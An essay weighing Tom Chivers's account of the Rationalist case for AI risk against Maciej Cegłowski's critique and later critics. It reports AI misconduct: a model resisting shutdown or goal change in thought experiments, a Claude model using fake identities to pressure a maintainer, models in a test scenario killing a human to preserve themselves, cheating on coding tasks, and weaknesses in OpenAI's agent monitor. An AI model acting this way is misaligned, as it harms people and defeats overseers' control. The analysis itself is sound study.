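# Tom Chivers on Maciej Cegłowski and other critics of the rationalist case for AI risk

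## The book and the argument it tests

In *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the British science writer Tom Chivers asks whether the Rationalists are right that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The Rationalists are a community, centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, that formed online around an interest in errors of reasoning and a worry about where AI is heading. Chivers took the title of his introduction from a remark someone made to him: "I don't expect your children to die of old age." The speaker was a Google engineer, according to the Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019). Writing about the book in the Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, Chivers explained that the Rationalists see two ways for the remark to come true: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, will either kill his children or make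 them immortal.

The Rationalists grew out of transhumanism, a movement whose members hoped to defeat death or to copy minds onto computers. They first met on email lists in the late 1990s and later gathered around a long series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, which became the community's main meeting place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the Rationalists' worry about AI into academia through his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in April 2024, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known.

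It also reached Chivers, who has a philosophy degree and was then writing for the Telegraph, which had him review Bostrom's book. He told the story in a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022). Many other reviewers joked about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, and missed the point that a machine can do exactly what its makers told it to do without doing what they wanted. Paul Crowley, a Rationalist who worked at Google, emailed Chivers to say that he had understood it, and suggested further reading. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Chivers, by then at BuzzFeed, wrote an article about the match. He was thinking of a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky treated Go as a better sign of general ability than chess, because brute calculation helps a player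 much less in Go. (When the Future of Life Institute republished Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo's wins (2016), it included his note that the program's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated what he wrote.) A literary agent read the BuzzFeed article and told Chivers to write about the Rationalists.

Chivers flew to Berkeley, rented a room above a nightclub and asked for interviews. Some Rationalists expected a hatchet job. Scott Alexander, who wrote the community's most popular blog, Slate Star Codex, bet one of them $1,000 for charity that it would not be one, and won. Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions over Skype, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in his *Book Review* (2019). Peter McCluskey, who had moved in Rationalist circles for years, wrote in his *Book review* (2019) that Chivers was often almost right, and blamed the inaccuracies mostly on the Rationalists'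 own explanations. The book is therefore a fairly safe guide to what they believe. Chivers is also sympathetic to them, which is another reason to compare his book with the work of a critic who is not.

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the book in 2019 with the subtitle *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*. Hachette lists the January 2021 paperback under its new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The book has 42 short chapters in nine parts, according to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble. Part 2, "The Paperclip Apocalypse", sets out the case for AI risk in about eighty pages. The next three parts explain how Rationalists try to think. Chivers then discusses the community and its "dark sides", including whether it is a cult, and the related charity movement, effective altruism. In the final part, he considers what he himself believes.

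### The case for AI risk, step by step

Part 2 opens with what AI is, its history and when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. On timing, Chivers relied in his Irish Times article on surveys of AI researchers, whose median answer gave a 90 per cent chance of superintelligent AI by 2075. That estimate is a forecast, as are several of the later steps in the argument. Other steps are logical claims about what follows if an agent has a goal, regardless of what anyone builds. A reader can accept all the logical claims and still reject the conclusion by disputing the forecasts.

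The argument begins with the gap between an instruction and the intention behind it. Chivers illustrates this with Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to do his work. The broom's obedience leads to disaster because the order didn't specify when to stop or what else Mickey cared about. The more famous example is a machine that runs a paperclip factory and whose only goal is to make paperclips. With enough power, it would turn everything into paperclips, including people, because nobody wrote them into the goal.

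Following an order to the letter can fail to achieve what was intended. That is a fairly trivial point of logic, but the claim that the makers of a powerful AI will fail to prevent this is a forecast. The Irish Times article offers some small-scale evidence from a 2018 paper about programs bred by evolutionary methods. One program, which had to beat others at noughts and crosses, won by playing impossible moves billions of squares off the board. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board of that size and crashed. Another program, which had to sort lists, deleted the files that held them and returned empty lists, which counted as correctly sorted. These cases show that such failures happen easily and that designers do not foresee them, though in both cases the designers could laugh at the result and try again. Chivers discusses why the makers of AGI might not get a second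 try in a chapter called "The cryptographic rocket probe, and why you have to get it right first time". Once a probe has launched, nobody can bring it back for repairs. Whether AGI will be like that depends on the later steps of the argument, above all on speed.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Chivers puts it more plainly in a chapter title, "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things". The Rationalists use the thesis to answer the objection that a truly intelligent machine would understand that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. It depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence, as the ability to solve problems, with wisdom and decency left out. In the conversation with Greenberg, Chivers granted that an AI might be perfectly able to work out that its makers wanted something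 else. They would still have to make it care. Knowing what people want requires an accurate model of them, which an agent can use for any purpose, as a good confidence trickster does.

This is a claim about what is possible. It means we can't assume that good values arrive automatically with intelligence, but it implies nothing about how likely anyone is to build a brilliant machine with a foolish goal. Some critics, including Cegłowski, reject even the possibility.

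The next claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as surviving and gaining resources. Chivers illustrates it with a machine that chooses whichever action leads to the largest expected number of chess wins. Suppose it expects a thousand more wins if it keeps running and none if it is unplugged. It will then rate any action that prevents the unplugging above letting it happen, as long as that action sacrifices fewer than a thousand wins. The machine doesn't need to fear death, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

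The machine applies the same calculation to attempts to correct it. If its owners propose to reprogram it to care about Monopoly, it compares the two futures by its current goal, and a future self that plays Monopoly would win hardly any chess games. Another chapter title has the machine say that no longer caring about chess would not help it win. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to acquire more, without any obvious limit.

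The reasoning is valid given its assumptions, but the assumptions are disputed. They are that the machine ranks its options by their effect on some goal in the world, looks beyond the game it is playing, and has some means of interfering with its off switch. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on a board and has never resisted being switched off. McCluskey thinks the chess example explains well why a simple AI would hold on to its goal, but is less sure about an AI with tangled, human-like goals. Chivers tried to cover that case with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. McCluskey replied that the Sirens might only have given him false beliefs about what would satisfy the wants he already had. It is hard to tell people's final goals from their means to those goals, and so it is also hard to say what "the goal" of any complicated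 mind is. The argument therefore holds for agents that fit its assumptions, but the claim that advanced AI will fit them is a forecast.

Together these steps explain the book's title, which comes from Yudkowsky's line, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He goes on to say that people are made of atoms, which the AI can use for something else. Aaronson compares this to how humans wiped out the woolly mammoth and the moa as a by-product of wanting other things. In this account, an AI could be dangerous without malice and without rebelling against its programming.

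The rest of the argument relies on forecasts of how an AI would get the power it needs. Chivers's chapter on "the brief window of being human-level" concerns how long AI would stay near human ability. In the Irish Times he observed that humans dominate the planet despite being, in the grand scheme of things, only slightly cleverer than chimpanzees. If the human range is that narrow, a steadily improving system could cross it quickly. Its improvement might also speed up, because an AI as clever as its makers would presumably be as good as they are at programming AIs. It could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described this process of recursive self-improvement in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion"; Rationalists call it "foom". Bostrom thinks the jump from below human level to far above it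 might take hours or days.

Whether the loop explodes depends on how fast the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never passes two years, so ability shoots upward within that time. If every doubling takes a year, growth is rapid but people can follow it. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth takes 512 years. All three cases count as recursive self-improvement. No one can tell from first principles which is right, and people who share the general worry disagree about it. The reviewer in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, who shares that worry, considers the explosion probably the most controversial premise among those who do.

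Chivers also passes quickly over why, if many companies build AIs of similar strength, the others could not stop a bad one. McCluskey found only vague hints of an answer in the book. Many leading Rationalists believe that the first AI to cross some threshold would gain a decisive advantage over all rivals. A very fast intelligence explosion would make that likely. McCluskey adds that it might be true even without one, and that the claim is controversial either way. The extinction story relies heavily on this claim.

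The last suggestion, which occurs to nearly everyone, is "But can't we just keep it in a box?" A machine with no connection to the outside world could do no harm, but it would also be useless. To be useful it has to tell somebody something, and then it can affect the world through whoever is listening. That follows logically, but it is a forecast that a superintelligence would be persuasive enough, or good enough at finding unforeseen weaknesses, to escape through such a narrow channel.

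### Cegłowski and the two views

Maciej Cegłowski heard this argument in Bostrom's version and thought it was dangerous to clever people. He is a Polish-American web developer who founded the bookmarking site Pinboard in 2009 and became known for caustic talks about the technology industry. On 29 October 2016, he gave a 45-minute talk at a conference in Zagreb, which he published on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The talk predates Chivers's book by nearly three years.

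Cegłowski began by stating the case he meant to attack as six premises: (1) thinking minds exist; (2) the brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does; (3) many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; (4) computers can still become much smaller and faster; (5) an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and (6) whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself. The first four are only claims about what is possible, and he raised little objection to them. The sixth combines two claims that Chivers's chapters treat separately: that an AI would have a reason to improve itself, which is instrumental convergence, and that it would succeed. The problem of an AI's goals is not among the six premises. Cegłowski raised it afterwards, remarking that in these stories AIs are evil by default, much as a plant on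 an alien planet would probably be poisonous by default. His version of the paperclip machine was a joke-telling robot that spends a weekend making itself funnier until humanity dies laughing. He called it a caricature and said that he wanted to vaccinate his listeners.

Cegłowski then proposed two ways to judge a persuasive argument for a strange conclusion. In his example, strangers in funny robes come to the front door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Taking the inside view means engaging with their argument by asking how they learned of the UFO and why they think it is coming. After an hour, their case may seem airtight. Taking the outside view means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concluding from experience that this is a cult, even without finding a flaw in the argument. Cegłowski gave such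 evidence weight because he considered himself very easy to persuade, and someone who finds every such argument compelling learns little from being persuaded by another. He had also read an essay by Scott Alexander, himself a Rationalist, about being convinced in turn by crank histories that contradicted one another.

This division fits the two lines of argument that Wood (2019), reviewing the book in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, observed critics of the Rationalists tend to use: that the danger is unreal or manageable, and that the people who fear it are somehow defective. But the outside view covers the record of similar claims as well as the character of the believers, and what that record suggests depends on which claims count as similar. Cegłowski's UFO cult is one candidate. Another is the example he used to open the same talk, about physicists in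 1945 who asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. That worry also sounded absurd, but the physicists took the inside view, did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

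## Cegłowski's objections to the argument itself

Cegłowski mainly disputed the last two of the six premises he found in Bostrom: that an artificial mind would develop at the speed of electronics and that it would want to improve itself. He also attacked two assumptions he had left off the list: that intelligence brings power and that a clever machine could have a foolish goal.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response corrects his account of Bostrom, who never claimed that every intelligent system would want to improve itself, only that self-improvement, if feasible, would serve many different goals. A single unambitious machine would refute the premise as Cegłowski put it, but not Bostrom's version.

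### What intelligence can do

Cegłowski complained that "general intelligence" is a slippery term that people use for human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding other people and predicting the future. He was particularly suspicious of treating intelligence like processor speed, so that a mind with more of it could imitate any mind with less. He said that, for all anyone knows, human-level intelligence is a trade-off, and a much cleverer mind would be crippled by despair.

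Cegłowski also argued that even if the term is clear, intelligence may not achieve much. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and an AI on a server would also have to rely on talking to achieve its goals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed. The castaways in the sitcom *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor but never managed to build a boat. This last example illustrates the most serious point, that much of what looks like individual intelligence is the stored knowledge and divided labour of a civilisation. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they made another chip.

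MIRI replied that the argument does not need an exact definition of intelligence. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines also makes them better at particle physics and drug design, and evolution cannot have supplied a separate module for each. As for the cat, people are easier to influence than cats because they understand language, act on abstract ideas and accept work from strangers. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there. The emus won one encounter, but the more adaptable side tends to win over repeated encounters. And an AI could start from everything humanity has written down and run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed, so it would not be in the position of a castaway.

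The answer about the castaways is partly a concession to Cegłowski's point. If an AI's power comes from its access to civilisation, the danger depends on what people connect it to as well as on how clever it is. Companies have since connected AI to a great deal. In a note beside *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny describes a case from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Having no body did not stop the model from trying to manipulate one maintainer, but that is far from overpowering a civilisation, and nobody knows how much power additional intelligence would give an AI.

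### The poet and the roommate

Cegłowski did not accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a brilliant mind can have a trivial goal. He argued that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He expected a real paperclip maximiser to spend its time writing poems about paperclips, or arguing about them on Reddit. He also described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*.

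MIRI answered the poetry objection with a thought experiment about a program that must choose between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. The program ranks the two plans by how many paperclips it expects from each, so it will choose the factory, however eloquent the case for poetry. It may need a very complex model of the world to make its estimates, but its goal can still be simple. A company can likewise have a complicated organisation and pursue a single number, its net present value.

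This shows that a very intelligent mind with a simple goal is possible, if a mind's picture of the world can be separate from how it ranks outcomes. Cegłowski has to deny that they can be separate and hold that, beyond some level of understanding, goals always become complex too. His evidence is human beings and a despairing robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Humans are one species with one evolutionary history, and Cegłowski had already granted that many other kinds of mind are possible.

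Even if Cegłowski is right that a paperclip maximizer might spend its time writing poems about paperclips, this does little to weaken the case for AI risk. Instrumental convergence still applies, because a machine with the goal of writing such poems will write more of them if it keeps running and acquires more computers.

The roommate is a better counterexample, because he doesn't seem to want more of anything. Cegłowski joked that an AI might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. Suppose an AI's only goal is to have one brownie tonight. Asking politely works 99 times in 100, and seizing control of the kitchen works 999 times in 1,000. An agent that maximises its chance of a brownie will seize the kitchen, even though its goal is tiny. The roommate would ask, and if no brownie came he would go back to his game. He is harmless because he doesn't try to raise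 his chances from 99 per cent to 99.9, and the argument for AI risk has to assume that advanced AI will.

MIRI admitted that humans are not maximisers, and took this as a hopeful sign that engineers could build AI with limited ambitions. It did not expect them to do so by default, because maximising is easier to specify than laziness and companies profit from systems that get more done. The first reason is weaker now, because nobody writes down the goal of a modern language model. Its dispositions come from training, so what matters is which dispositions training tends to produce.

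The evidence on that is still thin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" make this a weak claim, and an agent could have such a motive without being a maximiser of anything. Still, the finding makes it harder to count on AI being like Cegłowski's roommate.

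### Whether self-improvement runs away

Cegłowski's case against an intelligence explosion started from how AI worked in 2016, when researchers were making progress by training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. A trained network is opaque, and he saw no part of it that anyone could keep adjusting to improve it, short of retraining it on more data. He compared this to brain surgery, since no surgeon can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat. He also thought an AI would need a childhood, because it would have to learn by observing the world and dealing with people. Both are slow, and more intelligent animals take longer to develop.

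MIRI replied that a program, unlike a surgeon, can install a faster method of calculation in itself and restart. It can also learn from many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of medical experience, though only as records, which leave out much of what a doctor sees. Another objection was that neural networks need too much data to be a route to self-improvement. MIRI's main answer was that this might be true, but that it was worth starting work on the problem early anyway.

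Cegłowski described the engineering well, but a self-improvement loop did not need an adjustable part inside the network, because AI could help researchers design, train and debug the next model. For a while there was little sign that this saved time. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they used AI. In a February update, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI by then, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much faster. One reason was that cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who took part.

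METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much stronger evidence in November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public measurement is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

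The estimate is somewhat fragile. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the central judgement partly on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

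Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and total growth doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution of algorithms has to triple, from ½ to 1½. Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If output varies with the square root of each, tripling it on the same machines takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, very tentatively, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

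This arithmetic may lend Cegłowski some support, since a tenfold gain in labour produces only a twofold gain in pace. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling could be either the start of that process or a one-time step up to a new steady rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But he acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge which of these is happening.

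In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was taking over some components of the work while humans remained involved. The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

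These two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that assists scientists, and about 88 per cent of the lab's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. He did not claim that the loop runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). AI could do much of a laboratory's work without speeding up its overall progress if something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace. A company also has reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview. On this evidence, Cegłowski was wrong to think that networks that need large amounts of data could not support a loop of self-improvement, but nobody has shown that the loop leads to runaway improvement.

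### The insecure webcam

Cegłowski called one of his objections the argument from Slavic pessimism: "We can't build anything right." He said engineers cannot even make a secure webcam. When programmers tried to turn contract law into software with Ethereum, someone immediately exploited a design flaw and drained tens of millions of dollars. He asked how anyone could write a moral code for a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times, when the Rationalists themselves think there will be only one chance to get it right.

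Cegłowski argues that engineers who can't secure a webcam will probably fail to make a superintelligence safe. Bostrom could have made the same argument, because that failure is the risk he warns about. To weaken the case for risk, Cegłowski would have to add that people too clumsy to control a superintelligence are also too clumsy to build one. Webcams are a poor example of that, since people build them without being able to secure them. His pessimism does count against one proposed remedy, programming an AI with a complete and permanent set of human values. MIRI agreed that it was a good reason not to try. It preferred AI with limited tasks and low impact that people could correct, so that nobody would have to solve ethics at the first attempt.

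Events since then have mostly supported the pessimism. In 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production. But mistakes matter less if engineers can find and fix them in time, so a lot depends on how many tries they get.

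*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), argues that engineers will get many chances to align AI. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay answers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that engineers must align an AI while it is too weak to resist them, using methods that must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-founders see no such sharp line. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through similar intermediate stages in which people can observe problems and correct them. OpenAI's models became far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

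Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point with a story about hostile dragons that roast their keepers once they mature, however fast they grow up. The story depends on young dragons' behaviour being a poor guide to how they will behave as adults. Experiments could partly answer whether this is true of AI.

### Beyond experiment

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but completely inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". When the weblog Boing Boing recommended his talk in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, it quoted the line without those last four words, which are now out of date. MIRI conceded in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. It thought that where a failed test could be fatal, people had to rely more on argument and should state their ideas precisely enough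 for others to prove them wrong.

By 2025 there were AI systems to test, so critics changed their objection. Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about existing AI, rather than asking the two to produce a hostile superintelligence. They argue that if the theory predicts nothing about existing AI, no observation could ever count against it.

The theory is that training gives an AI alien preferences, much as evolution left humans with an unforeseeable taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-founders reject the comparison. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will reliably come to condemn lending money at interest if everyone around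 them condemns it. They also reject the claim that a model's friendliness reveals little because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They argue that the same reasoning would make us suspect that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be a poisoner.

Yudkowsky and Soares did offer some evidence in an online appendix. It includes a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, and one Claude model's habit of cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that it is human rather than alien. The two sides are disagreeing about how to interpret observations, which already makes the dispute unlike string theory. Anthropic's scenario bears directly on instrumental convergence, since the models might have accepted being switched off. But it was artificial, so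 it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The label "human" is also less reassuring than it sounds. One commenter on the essay observed that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it earlier, sceptics dismiss the set-up as a toy. That complaint is fair, but so is the objection it answers, that the theory cannot be refuted if bad behaviour in weak systems counts for it and good behaviour does not count against it. Researchers can now test whether models protect themselves or cheat, but not yet whether good behaviour would survive a large increase in power, so both sides are extrapolating on that question.

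According to Gavin Leech's Goodreads review of Chivers's book (listed there as *The Rationalists*, 2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, objected that no advocates of AI safety "have ever done any work in AI itself". Leech calls this a patently poor argument, and taken literally it is false. Two years before the book came out, MIRI listed ten AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that the concern had respectable support. A milder version of the objection is true of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who became known for their arguments rather than for building AI systems. But experience of building AI does not settle the dispute, since Barnett and his co-founders also have it and disagree with Hinton.

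## Judging the argument by the people who make it

Cegłowski did not expect his arguments on the merits to persuade everyone. He said many believers in superintelligence are clever enough to out-argue other people, so he added objections for listeners who had already lost the argument. These objections make up the outside view, which he had introduced with the example of robed visitors and their irrefutable case for a UFO. Some are reasons to doubt that AI is dangerous, while others are complaints about how the belief affects people and the technology industry, which could be fair even if the danger is real.

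### When a good argument is weak evidence

His best reason for doubt came from Scott Alexander. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history. The book seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but could not all be right. The story of Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors, even when he could not answer a crank. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, he learns nothing from finding an argument convincing and should keep the opinion he started with.

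Alexander put limits on this policy that Cegłowski left out. He trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and sets it aside only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He is also glad that some people never learn the habit, since only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. The policy works best on subjects where there are experts to rely on, such as the Bronze Age. AI researchers disagree with one another about the danger, so a listener who refuses to weigh the arguments still has to choose whom to believe.

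Cegłowski also thought that AI enthusiasts give people more credit for courage the more outlandish their ideas are. If so, that would be a good reason for distrust, because outlandish ideas would spread whether or not they were true. His main example was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google who believes he will never die. But Kurzweil is best known for his optimism about AI, so he is a poor example to use against the people who fear it.

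### A god one builds

In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence a religion for people who cannot believe in God and imagine building one instead. This god will be all-knowing and all-powerful, and it will be kind if the programmers did their job properly and the Devil if they did not. He said believers must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and added, "And of course, they need money!" He counted four routes to immortality: tiny medical machines might keep the body young, a brain scan might move the mind into a computer, an AI might reconstruct the dead from other people's memories, or, if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might restore a backup.

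Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the comparison at greater length in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. His clearest example is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church to worship an AI-based godhead, closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. Epstein also discusses Roko's Basilisk, an idea a user posted on LessWrong. In it, a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help bring it about, even those who had only heard the idea and ignored it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the post, saying it had done psychological damage to some readers. Epstein thinks people fall back on religious patterns because they fear death and want to feel in control.

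Much of this likeness is weak evidence. Anyone who warns of a real catastrophe will call it urgent and ask for money. Unlike Levandowski, who wanted to worship an AI, Yudkowsky wants to stop one from killing everybody. The promise of immortality is more suspicious, because people would like it to be true and may accept a bad argument for it. But wanting to live forever does not explain why parents would believe that AI will kill their children.

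### What the belief does to believers

Cegłowski asked, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" His first answer was a grandiose person. Bostrom imagines so many future people that, if the joy of each life were a single teardrop, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Multiplying a number like that by almost any probability gives a huge result. To take invented figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives is worth ten million lives on average, so by this reasoning it is better than the certainty of saving a million people now. Cegłowski had met this reasoning under communism, when the great future the country was building served as the excuse for everything being broken.

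That is an objection to a way of setting priorities that the case for AI risk does not depend on. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone now alive has reason to worry without counting future people. The objection does apply to people who admit the danger is extremely unlikely but still want to put it before everything else.

Cegłowski thought the most harmful effect was "AI cosplay", in which believers behave like the machine they fear. Bostrom's book lists six skills an AI would need to seize power: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Cegłowski said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI. Cegłowski compared such people to nine-year-olds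 in a tent who shine torches at its walls and mistake their own shadows for monsters.

The comparison suggests that ambitious people imagine a grasping superintelligence because they are grasping themselves, and that the idea may therefore be false. Their ambition might explain why the idea appeals to them. But the case for instrumental convergence is based on what would help an agent reach almost any goal, and its strength does not depend on who finds it appealing.

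Cegłowski's last complaint was that the idea distracts people from present harms. He imagined the physicists of 1945 worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the pressing questions about AI were how people would use it to exploit one another and how careless designers would build immoral behaviour into automated systems. In his view, the industry had created a powerful system of surveillance and social control, and the people in charge of it were thinking about something else. Worse, anyone who expects more data to lead to superintelligence has a reason to put more microphones in people's homes. Wood lists similar complaints about biased algorithms, lost jobs, inequality and more dangerous weapons.

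All of these harms could be serious and superintelligence could still be dangerous. If the physicists had calculated that the bomb would burn the atmosphere, nobody would have called their calculation a distraction. Critics who call AI risk a distraction are therefore assuming that the risk is small, not showing it, and their dispute is about how to divide money and attention. Even on that question, Cegłowski gave no evidence that technology companies, which were making money from collecting data anyway, would have collected less of it if their executives had never heard of superintelligence.

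### "Are they a cult?"

Chivers takes up the accusation that the rationalist community is a cult in chapter 34 of his book. Gavin Leech reports in a Goodreads review of the book that two of Chivers's interviewees made this accusation. Andrew Sabisky, who later worked briefly as a Downing Street adviser, called the community a sex cult, and David Gerard, a writer and long-standing critic of LessWrong, called it a money-spinning cult.

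Both accusations start from facts. Many Rationalists are polyamorous, having more than one relationship at a time with everyone's consent, and some live together in group houses. The Rationalists also have a founder whose writings newcomers study, believe the world may soon end, and support organisations that ask for donations to prevent it. The blog post *Polyamory is Rational* (2019) quotes Diana Fleischman's joke, from a book about the Rationalists, that they were not just a sex cult but did other great things too. The blogger asked friends whether they were holding cultish sex parties without him. They said no, and he attributed the rumour mostly to polyamory.

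According to another Goodreads reviewer, Dan Elton, Chivers replied that the accusation commits what Alexander calls the noncentral fallacy, which means condemning something by a label that technically fits it, when it lacks the features that make the label damning. In Alexander's example, someone opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law, by protesting peacefully against segregation. But people think badly of criminals because typical ones are greedy, prey on the innocent and weaken society, none of which was true of King. A defender who insists that King was no criminal turns the argument into one about a definition. It is better to ask what makes criminals bad and whether that applied to King.

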